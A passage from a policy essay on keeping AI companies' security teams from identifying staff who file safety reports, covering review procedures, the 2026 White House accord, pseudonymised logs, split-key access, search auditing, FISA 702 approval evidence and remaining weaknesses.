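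Banks have a similar problem. Compliance staff can put a company on a restricted list to stop traders dealing in its shares, but traders who see a new name on the list can tell that something is going on. So banks also keep a watch list that traders can't see, and compare trades with it. The reviewer would use the register in the same way. If the DLP software flagged a researcher for uploading a document to the website of the company's hotline supplier, the security team could easily mistake the upload for a leak. The reviewer would recognise it as a safety report and remove it from the analyst's findings. Later, the reviewer could check whether anyone in the register had been dismissed soon after a leak investigation.

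The third step can't depend on the register alone, because some protected reports never appear there. For example, an employee who writes to California's Attorney General doesn't have to tell the company. If the only known recipient of the information is a government official, the reviewer should refuse the request, however valuable the information is.

The outside analyst resembles a filter team, a group of prosecutors and agents who remove confidential exchanges with lawyers from seized files before their colleagues on the case see the rest. Courts have been increasingly wary of these teams. In 2006 the Sixth Circuit noted that they make mistakes and cited the case against Manuel Noriega, Panama's former ruler, in which investigators received tapes of conversations with lawyers. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a filter team from reviewing tens of thousands of emails from a Baltimore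 law firm, nearly all of which had nothing to do with the client under investigation. It objected that a judge had approved the team before knowing what the agents would seize, and had left prosecutors to make decisions that belonged to a court. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a filter team in 2021, but under a procedure that let the people claiming privilege examine the documents first.

These rulings are a good reason to use an analyst from outside the security team and to remove protected material before any investigator reads it. But an anonymous reporter can't go through the files first, because doing so would reveal who she is. The reviewer has to object on her behalf, and may not know which documents would identify her. Someone could ask her through the anonymous channel, which is another use for the two-way contact that SB 53's monthly updates require.

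### When the same facts reach the hotline and a newspaper

Suppose a researcher reports anonymously that a manager left a bad test result out of a safety review, and eight days later a newspaper publishes the same facts. As in the earlier example, 30 people both opened the test result and attended the meeting where the manager gave the instruction to omit it. The company has a legitimate reason to look for the newspaper's source, who may leak something more dangerous next time. But the obvious query, which lists those 30 people, would also show who could have written the anonymous report.

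A leak investigation at the US National Security Agency (NSA) shows how people who have complained can become suspects. In September 2002, three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about waste in a surveillance programme. In December 2005, the New York Times revealed that the NSA was monitoring Americans' communications without warrants. FBI agents looking for the newspaper's source searched the homes of all four in July 2007, but prosecutors charged none of them. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that colleagues who were supposed to protect sources had helped the Justice Department's leak investigation identify a fifth person, Thomas Drake, who had assisted with the complaint.

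Under the procedure above, the security team's request would cite only the newspaper article, because the team would know nothing about the report. The reviewer would see the overlap but give the standard answer without mentioning it. The approver might allow a search for contact with the newspaper in the month before publication. If the analyst found that an engineer had emailed the test results to the journalist, the security team would receive only that engineer's name.

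The case is harder if the analyst finds no trace of contact, perhaps because the source used a personal phone. The analyst could then ask for approval to list the 30 people and interview all of them, asking everyone the same questions about the newspaper and none about complaints. The list would stay with the analyst. If the interviews failed too, the company would have to close the case. A security team could fairly object that this lets careful leakers escape, though a list of 30 names wouldn't have identified the leaker either. The company mainly gives up the option of searching all 30 people's messages in the hope of finding something, which is also the search most likely to expose whoever made the safety report.

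The same employee might use the safety hotline and also leak to a newspaper. The security team would learn that she had contacted the newspaper, but not that she had used the hotline. The company could then discipline her for the leak without the people who decide the penalty knowing about her report. This gives companies a selfish reason to adopt the separation, because they can much more easily show that a dismissal wasn't retaliation if whoever ordered it didn't know about the report. The reviewer, who knows both facts, should still check that she isn't punished more harshly than other leakers.

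If an article quotes a safety report, the leak may have come from the reporting channel. The suspects then include the compliance staff, experts and directors who read the report, and the security team can't investigate them without learning that the report exists. The outside lawyer who serves as reviewer would have to run that inquiry, or hand it to another outside lawyer if the reviewer was also a suspect.

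The accused manager or a security analyst could still defeat the procedure. The manager will probably connect the article with Compliance's recent questions and may already have a good idea who was upset. The rules can only stop the manager from getting help from the security team. An analyst who has read the newspaper could run the obvious query without asking anyone, and only technical controls on the logs could prevent that.

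### What the developers and the White House accord provide

No AI developer appears to have published a separation like this, though OpenAI's policy contains some of the parts. It says the company confirms there are no conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report to an investigation team. In the EU, it makes Compliance the impartial function that oversees how the company receives and follows up on reports. But the conflict check concerns who should investigate a report, and the policy doesn't require the company to check whether the target of a leak investigation might have filed a report.

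OpenAI's policy also barely covers the third and fourth premises. AIWI found no separate route for reports about senior leaders, no right of appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and no information on how the company monitors its reporting system. Korbak and colleagues wrote to that committee only after OpenAI had dismissed them.

Anthropic has gone further on the fourth premise by committing to check compliance with its reporting policy through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first among frontier AI companies. AIWI had no details of what the reviews measure, and it mentioned no limit on searches by the security team in its account of the policy. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which is awkward because that officer oversees the safety policy the reports are about. Many reports will therefore reflect on the officer's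 work even when they don't accuse the officer of anything.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026, could have dealt with some of this. It calls for four layers of oversight: controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

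Those standards are for technical safety controls, which concern how models behave. None of Mascellino, Stan or Deutscher (2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*) mentions reports from staff or limits on the use of security logs. The standards therefore seem unlikely to address the separation, although the companies could still add it.

There is a good argument for adding this separation to the accord. An auditor checking whether a company's controls work should want to hear from staff who have seen them fail, such as the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. A board committee that already receives the auditor's findings could also appoint the reviewer and the approver, and the auditor could check the security team's searches as part of the audit. This would cost little compared with the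 rest of the accord.

But the accord is voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of that approach. Koch runs AIWI and so has a side in the dispute, and the reasons for the dismissals remain contested. The worry about self-policing doesn't depend on those reasons, though, because each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and Stan notes that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

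## Separating the security team from safety reports by technical control

An approval procedure can forbid a search for the person who wrote a safety report, but an analyst with access to the logs can still run that search. Technical controls can force the analyst to get someone else's help, or create a record that the analyst can't erase. Some of these controls are on sale, while others exist only as prototypes or designs. Most were developed for privacy in general, so how well they would protect a whistleblower is partly guesswork.

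### Recording less and deleting sooner

Nobody can search records that the company never made or has already deleted. But the thefts at Google and xAI suggest that deleting records too soon could also hide evidence of theft. xAI says it found Li's transfer after 17 days, so deleting its logs after a month would not have hidden the transfer. Google, however, didn't find Ding's first 500 or so files until nearly eight months after he had uploaded the last of them. If it had kept its network records for only six months, it would have found just the December uploads.

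Google traced those files through upload records, whereas a search for a reporter usually starts with records of who opened a document. A company could therefore keep upload records for two years but delete access records after 60 days. However, someone who photographs a screen leaves no upload record, so the company would have little evidence if it discovered the theft later. Early deletion could also hurt a reporter who needs the access log to prove that her manager had seen a bad test result, and it doesn't protect her if she sends her report in the week she reads the document.

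The company has to set its deletion schedule before anyone complains. If it wipes logs just after a complaint arrives, it may be destroying evidence.

*GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) describes a less drastic option. A company can replace names with pseudonyms, store the table that links the two in a separate place, and later delete the table instead of the log. Security staff could then still study old attacks. But this works only if the remaining entries don't identify people, and they often might. *Quantifying the Re-identification Risk of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2020) found serious privacy leakage in the vast majority of the event logs that process mining researchers commonly use.

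### Pseudonyms that an alert can reverse

Security software can look for theft without using anyone's name. To detect that an account opened 90 documents today instead of its usual 40, it needs only a consistent label for that account. The company then has to decide who can match the label to a name.

In some early systems, a privacy officer helped the security team reverse pseudonyms when an alert looked suspicious, according to *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy*. Biskup and Flegel, in *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, didn't want to rely on safeguards outside the system or under the control of potential adversaries, so they made identification depend on the evidence. In their design, log entries carry fragments of the identity behind them, and an analyst can recover the identity only after collecting enough fragments.

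The fragments come from secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose two suspicious events should be enough to reveal employee number 42. The system draws a line that starts at a height of 42 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 7. The first event carries the line's height after one step, 49, and the second carries its height after two steps, 56. Anyone with both can calculate 2 × 49 − 56 = 42. Someone with only one learns nothing about the employee number, because a line through that point could have started anywhere. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime number, and use curves instead of lines when they require more than two fragments.

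In the earlier example of behaviour scoring, this kind of control would replace the names of all but about 31 of the 3,000 staff with pseudonyms, and a search for everyone who opened a document would return 240 pseudonyms instead of names. But a researcher who copies 20 files as evidence for a safety report could easily be among the 31.

Whoever writes the alert rules could also use them to identify likely reporters. In *Privacy-Respecting Intrusion Detection*, Flegel (2007) limits the recovery of names to people involved in a detected misuse scenario, a restriction he calls "technical purpose binding". But an analyst could define opening a particular document and then visiting the reporting page as a misuse scenario. The system would then reveal the likely reporters automatically, so the company should require the same approval for a new alert rule as for a search.

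#### How often to change the pseudonyms

*PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) describes a newer system, designed partly for detecting insider attacks, in which the component that issues pseudonyms does not receive employees' names. A program at each log source scrambles the employee's name with a secret key and sends the result to a central vault. The vault returns a random pseudonym, which stays the same each time it receives the same scrambled name. It discards all pseudonyms at the end of a set period and can replace one sooner, after a certain number of uses.

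Changing pseudonyms regularly matters because an analyst can identify the person behind a fixed one by watching the office. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff whose start times are spread evenly over two hours, and an analyst notices when one researcher logs in on three mornings, to within five minutes. Two hours contain 24 five-minute intervals, so if the days are independent, each colleague has a 1 in 13,824 (24³) chance of matching all three. On average, only about 0.2 of her 2,999 colleagues will match, so the analyst can usually pick out her pseudonym and read everything she has done under it. If pseudonyms changed daily, the analyst could not link the three mornings, and about 125 colleagues would match her login time on each one. Real staff keep regular hours, which makes them harder to tell apart, but an analyst may also know about their meetings and holidays.

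Changing pseudonyms frequently also helps thieves. Ding took about ten files a week for nearly a year. With weekly pseudonyms, Google's software would have recorded this as about 50 different people taking ten files each.

Zimmer and colleagues think pseudonyms can reduce the loss of privacy but can't prevent it entirely. They left the procedure for revealing names to future work, so PEEPLL doesn't settle who should be able to request a name.

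#### Pseudonyms in a commercial product

Microsoft shows pseudonyms by default in Purview Insider Risk Management, a product that helps companies find staff who may be leaking or stealing data. An analyst sees a label such as "AnonIS8-988" next to an alert. But real names still appear in files and their metadata, in alerts exported to legal-search tools, and on the dashboard of an AI agent that ranks alerts. If an administrator turns the setting off, the product shows the names behind past alerts as well as new ones.

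In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Purview analysts would be able to read AI prompts and answers linked to signs of insider risk, even with pseudonyms switched on. According to heise's *Microsoft Purview*, authorised analysts can then reveal the user's name, and Microsoft planned to enable the feature by default. A pseudonym gives the writer of a prompt weak protection, because an analyst may recognise a researcher from her question or ask a language model who wrote it.

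### Splitting the key to the logs

*Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy* points out that Biskup and Flegel's approach works only if the system can predict which events might later require identifying someone. A theft that nobody anticipated, such as copying files through a notes app, might never reach the threshold. The company therefore needs another way to open its logs, preferably one that the security team can't use alone.

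*A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (Aßmuth, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every computer encrypt its login records with a public key, which can lock records but not unlock them. The company divides the matching private key among several groups, for example the employer, a works council that represents staff, and law enforcement, and all of them must combine their parts to read the records. Within each group, several people hold fragments and a majority can act, so one person's absence doesn't block an investigation. The scheme can also be set up so that only some of the groups are needed, or so that a particular group must always take part. It was still a proposal in 2024, with a prototype planned next.

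The choice of key holders matters as much as the cryptography. Suppose security, legal and the ombuds each hold part of the key to the logs, and any two can unlock them. The heads of security and legal could then unlock the logs without the ombuds, and they normally report to the same chief executive. If there are instead four holders, two of them outsiders, and any three can unlock the logs, at least one outsider must take part. In general, if *k* holders must agree and *m* of all the holders are insiders, at least *k* − *m* outsiders must take part.

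The table compares four rules. It assumes that each holder is independently available within an hour 90% of the time. It also assumes that security and legal always agree to improper requests from the chief executive, while each outsider independently agrees to 10% of them.

| Who must agree | Fewest outsiders | Chance of unlocking within an hour | Improper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
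| Any two of security, legal and the ombuds | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Any three of security, legal and two outsiders | 1 | 95% | 19% |
| Both outsiders and either security or legal | 2 | 80% | 1% |
| All four | 2 | 66% | 1% |

Under the three-of-four rule, an improper request succeeds if either outsider agrees, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Requiring both outsiders cuts this to 1% but makes the logs harder to open in an emergency. The backup holders that Aßmuth and colleagues suggest would make emergency access more reliable. If each of the four holders were a group of three people, any two of whom could act, the chance of unlocking the logs within an hour under the three-of-four rule would rise to about 99.5%.

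These figures hold only if the outsiders are independent. A law firm that gets most of its work from the company may agree to far more than 10% of improper requests. The ombuds isn't an ideal holder either, because the office stays out of formal investigations and a holder would have to help start them.

#### Opening one record instead of all of them

When the holders in Aßmuth and colleagues' scheme combine their parts, they rebuild the private key, and anyone who keeps a copy can read every record encrypted under it. The scheme in *Privacy-preserving storage of enterprise logdata using pseudonymisation and threshold cryptosystems* (Petersen, 2018) avoids this by never rebuilding the key. Each holder uses their part of the key to partially decrypt a single record, and the system combines the results to reveal one name.

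Petersen built and timed a prototype. Processing 100 log messages took 1.54 seconds without pseudonyms and 21.2 seconds with them, using a 2,048-bit key. The slower rate is fewer than five messages a second. A company whose 3,000 staff each generate 1,000 log entries a day would have to process about 35 a second on average, or seven times as many. This gap is probably not a serious obstacle, since Petersen ran unoptimised Python code on two computers, and the pseudonym software spent most of its time looking up existing pseudonyms rather than encrypting.

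*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, gives every event its own key. An auditor who needs to examine three events out of 1,000 gets three keys, which don't open the others. A similar log of staff activity would let an investigator see one suspicious upload without seeing what else the person did that day. However, the system derives each event's key from a wider key for the whole period, so anyone who gets the wider key, for example through a subpoena, can open everything from that period.

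Alert software can't read encrypted records, so a company would probably have to run its alerts on recent, pseudonymous logs and use the split key only to encrypt names and older records.

### Recording and reviewing every search

Even with a split key, someone needs to check what investigators do with the records they unlock. One way is to log every search in a form that the security team can't alter without others noticing. Each log entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash in the next entry. They could hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of the latest one.

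*VAMS* (2018) describes a log of requests for confidential data that both auditors and the people concerned can check for tampering. *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain* (2023) gives a reason not to leave such a log with a single keeper, who may want to remove incriminating entries. *VeilAudit* (2025), a proposal for blockchains, requires a set number of people to agree to reveal an identity and publicly records each approval.

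Microsoft's *Review activities with the Insider Risk Management audit log* describes a feature of Purview, a product companies can already buy, that automatically records what investigators look at and change. Customers can't turn the log off, but it deletes entries after 180 days, and both auditors and members of the main insider-risk group can read it. Barclays' board learned of its chief executive's search so late that a log like Purview's would already have deleted the record of his first request. An outside reviewer should therefore keep a separate copy for several years.

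#### What happened when the FBI had to approve its searches

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data provide some of the best evidence on whether search controls work. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, and the FBI can search this material for information about Americans. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) refers to several years of problems, including many searches that broke the rules. According to ArcaMax (2025), a 2024 law required staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for information about Americans.

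FBI searches about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 (Newsday, 2025), then rose about 35% to 7,413 in 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026). The inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be breaking the rules on a wide scale (Roll Call, *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702*, 2025). *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9% of the searches the Justice Department reviewed followed the rules. If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches, about 80 would have broken them.

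The approval requirement probably helped, but it can't be credited with all of the improvement, because the FBI had introduced other accountability measures in 2023. The inspector general also reviewed only about a year of searches and could not say that the problems were entirely over.

The official counts also missed some searches. FBI agents had a filter that let them pick someone who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's communications. According to Just Security, the FBI didn't treat this as a search, so it didn't track or count it. The Justice Department learned of the filter in August 2024, but the FBI didn't disable it until early 2025. An AI company could make the same mistake by recording searches of its log database but not questions to an AI assistant that can search the same data.

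#### Warning investigators and telling staff

Reviewing searches may also deter improper ones. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* studied hospital staff who had looked at patient records without permission, and found that an email warning after the first time was 95% effective in preventing them from doing it again. The trial wasn't randomised, so the true effect may differ. A warning also comes too late for a reporter if the first search identified her, though staff may be less likely to attempt an improper search if they know that someone reviews every search.

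In *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design*, Zieglmeier and Pretschner (2023) propose showing employees every use of their data. They tested the idea for three months with students in a simulated software workplace. The students felt empowered, and all of them thought it would improve a workplace. But the test didn't involve a real employer with trade secrets to protect.

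An AI company couldn't tell staff about every search immediately, because that would tip off thieves. It could tell them after an investigation closes, or after six months unless an outsider approves a longer delay. The notice would need careful wording. If the company told all 240 people who had opened a test result that someone had searched for its readers, it might also tip off the manager accused of hiding the result.

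### Exempting the reporting channel from monitoring

Visits to the reporting page are among the most revealing records, so a company might want to exempt that page from monitoring. But if DLP software ignores uploads to the hotline, a thief can attach stolen files to a fake report. The files would go to the hotline's supplier, and the thief could retrieve them if a two-way channel lets reporters sign in from home and download their own attachments. The company should therefore show reporters the replies they receive but not what they sent. It should also limit the exemption to one web address that the supplier uses for nothing else, so that a thief can't use the exemption to reach other services.

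Limiting the size of each report protects model weights well. At one megabyte per report, sending one terabyte of weights would take a million reports. If the channel accepted only text, up to 20,000 characters per report, a thief could encode about 15 kilobytes in each one and would need some 67 million reports. Neither limit would stop someone from sending a page about a secret training method. Limiting how much each person sends would be stricter, but the company would have to track who was using the channel. It could instead cap the total from all staff, but a thief or a prankster could then use up the allowance and block a real report.

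Text-only reports also protect the reporter, because attachments can contain hidden marks or her account name. But they are weaker evidence, since the compliance team has only her description and may need to find the original document. If it opens that document the next morning, the security team can see from the access log what the report was probably about. The company would need to restrict searches of the compliance team's activity too, or have that team routinely open many documents that nobody has complained about.

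Reporting from a personal phone avoids the company's network and laptop logs without exempting anything from monitoring, so it doesn't create a new gap. This works well for a written description, but a researcher who wants to attach a document has to move it to her phone first, which may break company policy and which the DLP software will flag as theft. If she photographs her screen instead, confidential material ends up on a device the company can't secure. A company could reasonably recommend personal phones for a first, text-only report, and offer a monitored way to hand over documents once the researcher has had advice.

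A company could hide which services its staff sign in to on work laptops. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (2023) describes Larch, a system that records every login but encrypts the service's name so that only the user can decrypt it. If a company used Larch for its reporting page, the login record would show that a researcher had signed in to something at 4:12 p.m., but not which service. The security team also couldn't see which services an intruder had reached with her account, and would have to ask her to check. Larch wouldn't hide the connection from the laptop's monitoring software or the network log.

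More simply, every company laptop could load the reporting page automatically once a day. The network log would then show visits from all 3,000 staff, so an investigator couldn't tell from the visits who had made a report. The laptops would also have to send a dummy message of a standard size, or a real report would still stand out. This would take little computing power and wouldn't require an exemption, but software on the laptop could still record what the researcher typed.

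### Ways around the controls

Administrators are the most obvious weakness. In Petersen's design, the program that replaces real names with pseudonyms receives those names, so whoever runs it can see who is behind each new pseudonym. Petersen recommends restricting access to the program after setup, and requiring two people to act together or at least recording what administrators do. The prototype also created the whole key in one place before dividing it, which gave an administrator a chance to copy it. *AnonShield* (2026), a newer tool for security teams, lets a single administrator with the database and the key reverse its pseudonyms, so a company that didn't put the two under separate control would still have to trust that administrator.

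The systems that feed a company's central log often keep names as well. Even if the company replaces every name in the log, the document software might still show a file's owner who opened it. If the owner is the manager accused in a safety report, the manager can get those names without the security team's help.

Outside suppliers may also hold copies, because some companies pay another firm to monitor their logs. *Anonymization of Event Logs for Network Security Monitoring* (Rasic, 2020) explains that this firm's analysts may see employees' personal data in clear text. The company would have to replace names before sending the logs out, and make sure its suppliers delete their copies on the same schedule.

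A real theft could also justify quick access to names. Security teams have good reason to resist delays, especially at a company with weak security. After OpenAI disclosed the hidden recording device in October 2026, several former employees said they weren't surprised, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Staff had raised concerns about the company's security even before it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

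Many investigations can wait for key holders to respond. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that a routine sweep found a recording device nine days before the FBI arrested the engineer accused of planting it. When files are leaving the network, the system can lock the account behind a pseudonym without telling the analyst whose it is. In the few cases that need a name immediately, a security officer could have emergency access to one account for 24 hours, and the system would automatically notify every key holder. If the team used emergency access every week, the key holders would know that it was avoiding the normal procedure.

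Technical controls are much less useful against someone who gets permission to look for a newspaper's source and uses the results to work out who wrote a safety report. The company can make this harder with some tools. If it has a leak-search tool like the one OpenAI reportedly uses, it could make the tool accept only links to articles on approved news sites, so that an analyst couldn't paste in an unsigned report. This wouldn't help if a newspaper had published the same facts.

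None of these controls affects what colleagues remember. In the earlier example, the logs left 30 people who might have complained about the manager. If the manager remembers that only three of them, including the reporter, objected at the meeting, the manager's chance of guessing correctly rises from one in 30 to one in three.
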